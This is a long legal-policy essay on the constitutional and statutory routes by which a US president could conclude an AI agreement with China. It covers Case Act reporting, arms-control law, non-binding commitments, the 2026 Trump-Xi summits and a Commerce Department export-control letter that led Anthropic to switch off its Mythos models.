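Since 2023 the State Department has had to publish the legal authority for each international agreement it reports to Congress under the Case Act. The Congressional Research Service examined a selection of the filings from October 2023 to October 2025 and found that officials cited statutes most often and treaties least often. For several agreements, they cited only Article II of the Constitution.

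President Joe Biden relied on Article II alone for the security agreement he signed with President Volodymyr Zelensky in June 2024. The ten-year agreement committed the United States to help build up Ukraine's forces and to consult Ukraine within 24 hours of a new attack. The State Department cited the president's powers under Article II, section 2, as commander in chief and in the conduct of foreign relations. The Trump administration cited only the foreign relations power for its 2025 agreement on a US-Ukraine investment fund. Other agreements based on Article II alone covered American forces in Ecuador, classified information shared with Italy and Estonia, and economic cooperation with countries in the Indo-Pacific.

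The law requires officials who rely on Article II to explain why. A phrase in brackets barely explains their reliance, particularly since Article II never mentions a power to conduct foreign relations. When officials also cite a statute, they often don't say whether they think they need the statute.

This habit helps a president who wants to sign something quickly, because the State Department can publish one line and wait to see whether anyone objects. It has worked for larger agreements than a hotline. Hathaway thought the 2008 agreement on keeping American troops in Iraq clearly exceeded the president's powers, but it took effect despite a year of protests from members of Congress.

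### How the State Department chooses a form

When more than one procedure is constitutional, the State Department tells its lawyers to consider eight factors:

1. How far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation.
2. Whether the government intends it to affect state laws.
3. Whether it can take effect without new legislation.
4. How the United States has handled similar agreements.
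5. What Congress prefers.
6. How formal the agreement should be.
7. How long it will last and how quickly the government needs it.
8. How other countries handle similar agreements.

The manual doesn't rank these factors or say how many must support the same choice, so an administration could probably defend whatever choice it had already made. If the lawyers have serious doubts, they are supposed to consult Congress.

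Still, the factors separate the five clauses fairly well. The hotline needs no new legislation and has close precedents. The inspections and the limit on frontier models would affect a whole industry for years and need a statute, and the United States has never agreed to anything similar. By the State Department's standards, those two clauses should go to Congress.

### Whether an AI limit is an arms limit

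A 1961 arms control statute may rule out a sole executive agreement. The relevant provision, section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars actions that would commit the country to reducing or limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes a further law.

A frontier model is probably not an armament. The same chapter of the U.S. Code defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds" but doesn't define armaments, which in ordinary English are weapons and military equipment. Section 2576 supports a narrow reading because it treats armaments and programmes "involving technology with potential military application" as separate categories. Congress evidently didn't think that every technology with military uses was an armament. General-purpose models and the chip clusters they run on fit the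 second category much better. Section 2573(b) is also limited to the armaments "of the United States", which most naturally means the government's own and so excludes a company's model or data centre.

A model that the Defense Department has built into a weapon, however, or a cluster that runs its targeting, could well be an armament or part of one. An objector could also argue that a cap on private models limits the armed forces indirectly, because the military buys its models from the same companies. This argument has some force, since AI may come to matter more to military strength than many weapons do. But it would also make a limit on commercial satellites or shipyards arms control, and Congress wrote "armaments" when it could have written "military potential".

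The next difficulty is the opening words, which forbid action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". An Act is a statute, so read literally, the section doesn't apply to a president who relies only on Article II. The section's history strengthens this reading, because until 1994 the text said "any other law", which could arguably include the Constitution.

The rest of the sentence supports the objector's reading. Congress made an exception for the treaty power, which comes from the Constitution, and that exception would be almost unnecessary if the section covered only actions under statutes. The section's purpose also supports this reading. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) concluded that Congress had passed the original version to prevent a president "from acting on his own in making arms limitation agreements".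 The objector's reading seems slightly better overall, because the literal one would let a president avoid the section by not citing a statute. But the executive's lawyers, who would be advising the president, would have a respectable argument for the literal reading.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) distinguishes independent powers, which a president can use until Congress restricts them, from exclusive powers, which Congress cannot restrict. Limiting arms is unlikely to be an exclusive power, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy. The Justice Department (1996) did object when Congress tried to require the treaty procedure for changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but that dispute involved the powers to interpret existing treaties and to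 recognise states.

The section covers only legal obligations, so it does not apply to a non-binding promise. It probably also allows a president to agree to a temporary freeze while Congress considers a permanent agreement. In 1972, while both SALT I agreements awaited approval, Nixon and the Soviets agreed not to do anything the agreements would forbid. The Justice Department thought the freeze was lawful because Nixon was asking for Congress's approval, though it admitted that "a technical argument to the contrary could be made." A president who does not intend to ask for approval could not easily use this precedent.

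Individual members of Congress usually can't sue a president over such an agreement, because judges require plaintiffs to show a personal injury. Judges may also treat the choice of procedure as a political question, meaning one for the elected branches. A federal appeals court did so in 2001, when it dismissed a claim that the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as a treaty. A claim under section 2573(b) would be somewhat stronger, because judges would be interpreting a statute, which is their normal work.

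If officials tried to enforce a limit on AI models against a company, the company would have a real injury to sue over. But instead of relying on section 2573(b), it could argue more simply that no statute let officials enforce the limit. The section matters most for a promise about the military's own systems, and it is hard to think of anyone who could sue over such a promise. Congress itself would have to defend the section, perhaps by refusing money.

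### The critical minerals agreement

Presidents can also stretch a statute to cover an agreement that Congress never had in mind. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a tax credit for electric cars that depended partly on whether the battery's minerals came from the United States or a country with a "free trade agreement in effect". Japan had no such agreement. On 28 March 2023, it signed a short agreement on critical minerals with the United States, and the Treasury treated Japan as a free trade partner in rules it completed in May 2024.

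The agreement cut no tariffs. Much of it confirmed existing obligations or called for the two countries to confer. One of its few specific promises was to keep mineral exports untaxed, but the Constitution already forbids the United States to tax exports.

The Biden administration stretched the term "free trade agreement" to cover this deal. All earlier American free trade agreements had removed tariffs on substantially all trade with the partner, and Congress had approved every one. The administration also stretched its authority to sign the deal. It generally held that the statute on the US trade representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, allows that official to conclude trade agreements. The statute gives the representative "lead responsibility" for negotiating trade agreements but doesn't mention concluding them. The administration could point to 30 years of practice, and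 one scholar has counted 1,225 smaller trade deals made without specific approval. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the laws containing this language also set out careful procedures for Congress to approve trade agreements, which would be odd if the representative could ignore them.

The deal's classification is uncertain. *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, treats it as a sole executive agreement, while the Congressional Research Service calls such deals "hybrid" because they rest partly on a disputed reading of a statute.

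Members of both parties objected. Richard Neal and Ron Wyden, two senior Democrats on trade, said that the Biden administration had no authority to enter free trade agreements unilaterally. Others introduced measures to overturn the Treasury's rules. Congress later ended the credit for all cars acquired after September 2025, without settling the dispute. It had been more direct about a similar agreement with Taiwan. A 2023 law approved that agreement but declared that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". Biden signed the law, though he objected to other parts of it.

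The administration got its agreement, and Japan got access to the credit for as long as the credit existed. But Japan's benefit depended on a tax law that Congress could change at any time.

### Clauses 1, 2 and 3

Clause 1 is the easiest to justify. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through an agreement that the Office of Legal Counsel lists among military agreements made without Senate approval. Incident reports also have a precedent. In 1971 the same two governments agreed, again without Senate approval, to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

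Those incidents would have involved the governments' own weapons, but reports on AI incidents inside companies could contain trade secrets. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and a sole executive agreement might not count as that authority. The drafters could avoid the problem by letting each government leave out confidential business information, though this would make some reports less useful.

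Clause 2, on human control of major military decisions, is nearly as safe, because the president commands the forces. A rule about who makes a decision doesn't reduce the forces or restrict their weapons, though a critic could say that the clause limits the forces and therefore needs a treaty or statute under section 2573(b). That section covers only reducing and limiting, while the statutory definition of arms control lists "limitation" and "control" separately. In 1972, Nixon's administration signed an agreement with the Soviets on how warships and aircraft should behave near each other, without sending it to Congress.

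The nuclear half of the clause changes little, because American policy for years has been to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a badly drafted rule on "major military operations" might require a person's approval each time a missile defence system fires, when there are only seconds to act, which could have significant military consequences. The clause should apply to the decision to begin an operation, not to individual shots.

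Under Clause 3, changing the licence rules for AI chips is easier than promising to keep them changed. Officials can make the change under powers that Congress has delegated. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for weapons, in which the Constitution largely gives Congress authority over arms exports, but Congress has handed much of it to the executive and congressional oversight has eroded since the 1980s. It is less clear whether the power to change a rule includes the power to bind the United States to keep it changed.

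The same argument has come up over President Trump's 2025 tariff deals with Britain and the EU, which so far appear to be non-binding. Supporters say that if Congress lets a president raise and lower tariffs, it also lets the president agree with another country on how to use that power. Opponents reply that Congress expressly authorizes binding agreements when it intends to allow them, and one trade statute does let officials "enter into binding agreements". The opponents' reading of the statutes is stronger. A president could rely on Article II instead, but the potato case and the Taiwan law would both weigh against a binding promise about exports. A later statute restricting chip sales to China would override the promise in domestic law, as it would a treaty.

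A careful president would therefore make clauses 1 and 2 binding and keep clause 3 as a political promise, carried out through ordinary licensing. The Chinese government might not accept that, because chips are probably what it wants most from the agreement and it would be getting the weakest commitment on them.

### Whether an agreement could displace state AI laws

Some US states have their own AI laws. California's 2025 law requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. A president might hope to override such laws through an agreement with China, because valid executive agreements are "fit to preempt state law, just as treaties are" (*Garamendi*, quoted by Mayer Brown).

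An executive agreement must be valid to override state law. Suppose the president promised China to keep incident reports under clause 1 confidential, and a state required companies to publish the same reports. The state requirement would directly conflict with the promise. The president's power to make that promise would be fairly secure, and the federal government would have a good case under *Garamendi*. But most state rules would not conflict with clauses 1 to 3. For example, a company can send an incident report to California while the federal government sends a separate one to China.

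A clause stating that only national rules apply to AI developers would be much harder to defend. It would regulate a domestic industry, which is Congress's job, and presidents have no long practice of doing this by agreement, as they had with claims settlements. *Medellín* also weighs against it, because the Supreme Court refused to let a president override Texas's court procedures even to meet an undisputed treaty obligation. Congress has also shown some reluctance to block state AI laws itself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. A judge applying Jackson's test could take that vote as a sign that the president was acting against Congress's wishes, although a rejected proposal is weaker evidence than a statute.

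## Non-binding commitments and the Trump-Xi record on AI

A president who doesn't want to go to Congress and doubts that Article II supports a binding agreement can instead make a non-binding commitment, which is a political promise that creates no legal duty. If the United States breaks one, China can complain, retaliate or stop honoring its own commitments, but it has no claim under international law. Every AI commitment Xi has made with an American president so far appears to be non-binding.

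Presidents now make some of their most important international agreements in non-binding form. The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway wrote a few years ago that "most of the consequential (and often controversial) international agreements" of the previous three administrations were non-binding. Molly Nixon (2026) quotes them in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* to support her argument that Congress has lost track of what presidents promise.

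### Telling a political promise from a binding agreement

Whether a document is binding again depends on what its words and circumstances show the governments intended. American officials who want a document to be non-binding usually word it to make that clear.

| | Binding agreement | Non-binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What each government does | It "shall" act or "agrees to" act | It "should", "intends to" or "plans to" act |
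| What the text calls the governments | "Parties" | "Participants", or just the countries' names |
| How it starts | It "enters into force" | It "becomes operative", or starts on a date |
| Legal status | Often a clause on consent, disputes or withdrawal | Often a sentence saying that it creates no legal obligations |

No single word determines whether a commitment is binding, and ceremony is an especially poor guide. In 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed a long, solemn document in Helsinki on borders, security and human rights. It was non-binding, and they stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Roosevelt's 1933 deal with the Soviets was an exchange of letters, but the Supreme Court enforced it.

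The State Department has long regarded a vague promise, with no objective way to tell whether anyone has kept it, as unlikely to be a binding agreement. A promise to "strengthen communication" on AI is vague in this way. A promise to report the theft of a frontier model within 24 hours is specific enough to be binding, so if its drafters meant it only as a political commitment, they would need to say so clearly.

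Whether a commitment is binding is harder to judge when the two governments have published no common text, as is usual between the United States and China on AI. Norway's foreign minister bound his country in 1919 with one spoken sentence, so a commitment can be binding without a signed document. But the AI announcements are mostly general, and neither government has described them as legal obligations, so a court would probably treat them as political.

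Under U.S. law, a non-binding promise needs very little legal support. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department had cited only Article II for every such commitment it reported through October 2025, each time with the same statement about the president's power to represent the nation. An appeals court took a similar view in 1974, after a consumer group sued over the State Department's success in persuading Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. The court ruled that the president could seek and accept these promises because they weren't legally binding.

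A non-binding promise is easy to make, but it gives the president no new power. A president who promises Xi to slow down American AI companies has no more authority over them than before.

### Geneva and Lima under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The governments gave separate accounts of the meeting and published no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. Neither side made a promise about AI itself. They set no date for another round and held none under Biden.

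Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed that their militaries should develop AI in a prudent and responsible way. China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, so this time the two accounts agreed on a fairly specific statement. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a multi-country document on military AI that included similar language, which suggests that Xi found it easier to affirm the point with Biden than to endorse it alongside dozens of governments.

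The Lima statement is still weak. It affirms a need rather than promising an action, and the leaders didn't define "human control". A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles formally controls the decision but has hardly any control in practice. The statement doesn't cover the early-warning systems or the advice that a leader would rely on. No one outside either government can check whether that government is keeping to it. The French news agency AFP noted 18 months later that little further cooperation had followed.

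### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has done most of the public talking about AI diplomacy with China, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, AFP reported.

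Bessent and Guo both said there would be talks, but Guo, as quoted by AFP, did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Bessent seems to have used "protocol" to mean working procedures, though the word can also be the title of a binding treaty. He did not say which models he meant or how either government would keep them out of the wrong hands.

Both governments had a new reason to talk. Anthropic, an American AI company, had withheld its model Mythos from public release because hackers could exploit it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described China's reaction in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, she wrote, but then began to worry that American firms would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. She thought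 this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Her argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on goodwill. It also implies that China will want access to defensive tools, which a hotline doesn't provide.

### The Washington summit

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive, and as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

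The summit produced the most concrete commitment so far. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel between them for AI incidents. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the Friday, and China's State Council published its own version on the Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

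The two passages are almost word for word the same, so officials had evidently agreed on them beforehand, but they differ in a few small ways. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's new term for advanced AI, while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese passage did not use it.

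None of this changes what the governments promised, but it leaves two official texts and no agreed way of choosing between them. That is a minor nuisance for a hotline, but in a limit on new models, a one-word difference could decide whether a company had to stop.

The vagueness about the channel matters more. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The same summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear whether the two countries would use that arrangement or the AI channel after a military accident involving AI.

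Some people in China noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. It suggested that they first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report. It warned that the channel could not remain a spoken arrangement. This agenda is sensible and more detailed than anything American officials have published. Asking for consequences when a government fails to report also comes close to asking for a binding agreement.

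### Whether the dialogue met in November

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

A month later Bessent was more forthcoming. He said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for serious incidents. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the talks were still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who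 would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

November has passed, and neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. If there was no meeting at all, then within ten weeks of setting their only deadline on AI, the two governments missed it.

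### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different promises. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and another is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

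An air defence system that chooses which incoming missile to shoot at is making a military decision but not launching a major operation, so the broader promise would cover it and the narrower one would not. Both promises are also looser than the Lima statement in that they require a person to be "involved" rather than in "control", and an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button is involved.

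China's official account does not confirm what Bessent said. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This sentence does not mention weapons, operations or military decisions, and it presents Xi's view of what the countries should do rather than an agreement.

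The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), gives more of Trump's side of the conversation. In it, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but does not mention the military. The only new joint commitment it records is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the phrase the two governments now use for their relationship.

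The gap could have a few explanations. Xi may have agreed but preferred not to discuss his armed forces in public. He may have said only that AI should stay under human control, and Bessent may have heard something more specific. Or the leaders may have agreed on a principle that their officials haven't yet put into words. The idea fits what Xi accepted in Lima, so he probably didn't reject it. But Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed the military promise, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

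Bessent's interview would be a poor basis for a legal claim. International law does not presume that a treasury secretary can bind a country, and military operations are not his responsibility. Trump and Xi could have bound their countries by speaking to each other, but China would have to show that they meant to. So far, only the US government has described the Shenzhen understanding, and China's own account of the conversation doesn't mention the promise.

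### What presidents must tell Congress

Congress might be able to find out more. The Case Act of 1972 originally required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty, within 60 days of its taking effect. Presidents could avoid the act by making non-binding deals. In 2022 Congress partly closed this gap by extending the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments".

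The State Department must send Congress the text of certain non-binding instruments every month, explain the legal authority for them, and publish them within 120 days of their becoming operative. These rules cover an instrument if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. State Department officials judge the impact partly by the instrument's importance to relations with another country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether it would require changes to American law.

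The written request is useful because it doesn't need a majority. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee demanded the text of an arrangement under which El Salvador detained people removed from the United States. The State Department included the two governments' diplomatic notes in its report the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service.

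The September commitment on AI ought to qualify for publication because it is important to relations with China and there is plenty of public interest in it. If the channel became operative when the leaders announced it, the State Department would have to publish the text by late January 2027. Officials could reply that there is no single text, only two press releases, or that the channel isn't yet operative. A letter from one senior senator would at least make them state which reason they are relying on.

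The Shenzhen understanding could fall outside the act altogether because the act excludes non-binding instruments made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exclusion is large. Molly Nixon reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway sued for information about them. The Defense Department would probably have to carry out a promise about how commanders use AI. A senator could argue that the president made the promise on his own constitutional authority, but the exclusion also covers instruments carried out under the department's authorities.

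The other reason is that perhaps nobody wrote the promise down. The act requires officials to put oral international agreements into writing, but has no similar rule for non-binding promises. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts might read the difference as deliberate, and suggests that Congress clarify the law. Until Congress does, a president can keep an AI promise to Xi off the State Department's list by making it orally and leaving the details to the military.

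Even when the act clearly applies, officials often miss its deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 311 unclassified agreements and non-binding instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third reached Congress late, and one took almost five months. The State Department also missed its deadline for publication about half the time. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, says things have since got worse.

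Molly Nixon proposes that Congress automatically block funding for any agreement reported late. That might work for foreign aid or a new military base, but it would be less effective for AI, because a hotline needs almost no funding and a promise about military decisions may need none.

### The memorandum with Iran

The 2026 memorandum with Iran shows how much a president can now try to do through a non-binding agreement. Trump began a war with Iran on 28 February without asking Congress, and later announced a "Great Deal" that would bring peace to the region. The deal was a memorandum of understanding whose text was not public when he announced it. It was about a page and a half long, and Vice President JD Vance called it a "very general document", according to *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs*, published in *Executive Functions*, a newsletter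 on presidential power. The newsletter argues that non-binding agreements now face "no real constitutional constraints".

Iran is a special case because a 2015 law lets Congress review any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, whether or not it is binding. Congress passed the law while President Obama was negotiating a non-binding deal with Iran. The president has to send Congress the agreement and can't lift sanctions imposed by statute while Congress considers it.

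If the 2026 memorandum concerns the nuclear programme, the review law probably applies, but *Executive Functions* calculates that review would delay sanctions relief by 60 days at most. To stop a deal, Congress has to pass a resolution of disapproval. Opponents usually need 60 senators to end debate, and in 2015 they got only 58. The president can veto a resolution that passes, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. Thirty-four senators can therefore save a deal, the same number that can defeat a treaty.

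No comparable law covers AI. Congress could write one that imposed a waiting period before any promise to China on chips or models took effect, but the president could veto the bill. So a president who wanted to trade AI restrictions for something else from Xi could announce the exchange first and leave Congress to object afterwards. The main limit would be practical, because a promise about private AI companies depends on people who don't work for the president, unlike an order to stop bombing, which goes to officers who must obey it.

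### Whether non-binding promises work

It is tempting to conclude that such promises are worthless. Two earlier cases suggest otherwise, though neither is a clean success.

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. He also promised to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and he invited the Soviets to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides signed no agreement on these promises, which are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

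By the middle of 1992, the American weapons were back in the United States, and all the Soviet short-range warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had been moved to Russia. For comparison, the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals took nine years to negotiate. Estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, and American officials now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000.

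The first range is wide because the promises included no inspections and no exchange of numbers, so nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it destroyed, or when. The State Department concluded in 2020 that Russia was not keeping all its promises. Some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway, because the Soviet economy was collapsing and many of the weapons were old. Even so, the two sides withdrew thousands of American and Soviet warheads from the field within a year, and their leaders acted quickly because they did not need a treaty.

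It helped that Bush wanted Soviet warheads secured before the Soviet Union broke up, and that Gorbachev could not afford to keep them scattered. Each leader could also carry out his promise by giving orders to his own armed forces.

Obama and Xi's promise on commercial hacking was a harder test because China stood to lose something by keeping it. On 25 September 2015, they announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. Both governments published the promise, which did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

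FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, tracked break-ins by 72 groups that it believed operated from China. It counted more than 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise, so the promise can't explain all of it. FireEye credited several other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the Obama administration had also signalled that it was preparing sanctions. FireEye added that the remaining hackers had become more selective, so the damage may have fallen less than the number of break-ins.

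The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from restraint. For two or three years, the promise probably reinforced a decline that pressure had started.

In either case, a binding agreement would have given the injured side a legal complaint, but no court was likely to hear it. Inspections would have helped more in 1991. Governments seldom let inspectors in without a binding agreement, although Iran did under the non-binding 2015 nuclear deal. Washington did not need China's permission to check for hacking, because American companies could see many of the break-ins on their own networks, but China's promise carried no lasting penalty for breaking it.

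These two cases are well known, and most failed promises may have been forgotten, as the Geneva talks nearly were. Non-binding promises may therefore fail more often than these cases suggest. But even a high failure rate wouldn't show that the non-binding form caused the failures, because leaders tend to choose it when trust is low or time is short. For an AI agreement, I would look less at the form than at whether each government wants the result, can achieve it through its own orders, and will notice if the other cheats.

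### Clauses 1 and 2

Clause 1 of the invented agreement requires a hotline and the reporting of serious incidents. The September commitment provides the hotline, at least on paper, but doesn't clearly require reporting. Bessent has described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other, but neither published text says that they must.

The hotline itself loses little by being non-binding, because no treaty can make an official pick up the phone. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a telephone link had connected the two defence ministries since 2008. Beijing had also cancelled several military talks the previous August, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The AI channel is most likely to fail because one government suspends it over something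 unrelated to AI, just when it is most useful. The leaders could reduce that risk by promising to keep the channel open during other disputes and by testing it every month.

A commitment to report AI incidents needs more detail. A workable text would name an office on each side that answers at any hour, list the events to report, and set a deadline for the first warning. The events might include a model copying itself outside its developer's control or the theft of a frontier model, and the deadline might be 24 hours. The governments could put all of this in a non-binding document. The first warnings would have to leave out companies' trade secrets, but a warning can be useful without explaining how the model works.

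Clause 2 requires a human to make the decision before any nuclear launch or major military operation. A political promise suits it fairly well, because the president can carry out the American half by ordering the armed forces to follow it. The difficulty is that neither country's officials can look inside the other's command systems to see who decides, and making the clause binding would not change that.

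The Shenzhen understanding falls short of the clause even if Bessent described it accurately, because it requires only that a human be involved. The leaders could improve it with one published sentence, identical in English and Chinese, saying that a human must decide. The nuclear half should be easier, since both governments already published matching words after Lima. For the other half, they would have to define a "major" operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

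## What a president can order AI companies to do

If a president promised China clauses 4 and 5 before Congress had passed a law for them, the president would have to make private AI companies comply using powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

The need for a statute comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel mills case in which Justice Jackson wrote his opinion on presidential power. With steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the order had to rest on a statute or the Constitution, and rested on neither. The Defense Production Act provided a way to take private property, but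 Truman's lawyers thought its procedure too slow and cumbersome. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle strikes.

The Korean War did not give Truman this power, so a promise to Xi is unlikely to give it to a later president. *Medellín* supports the same conclusion.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, reviews the statutes that might apply. It concludes that existing powers can support parts of a system for tracking and licensing AI, but not a full one. The Trump administration has since used one of these powers more aggressively than most lawyers expected.

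### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law can also treat that as an export to China, called a "deemed export".

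Officials can stop a particular export without changing the list by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It keeps them confidential, and public rules often follow. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the general statute under which companies sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers under the export statute or violated the Constitution, but not merely that they decided badly.

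The power has two important gaps. The rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so export controls are weakest against models already published for download. Until 2026, the Commerce Department also did not treat remote use, which is how most people use frontier models, as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server, without receiving the technology or source code, has not received an export.

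### The events of summer 2026

Officials began work on a new AI order because of the hacking risks of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. A draft from May would have let the government use new models for up to 90 days before developers gave them to other outside partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

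That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government early access and work with it to pick the first outside users. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers unchanged.

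Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. The letter covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

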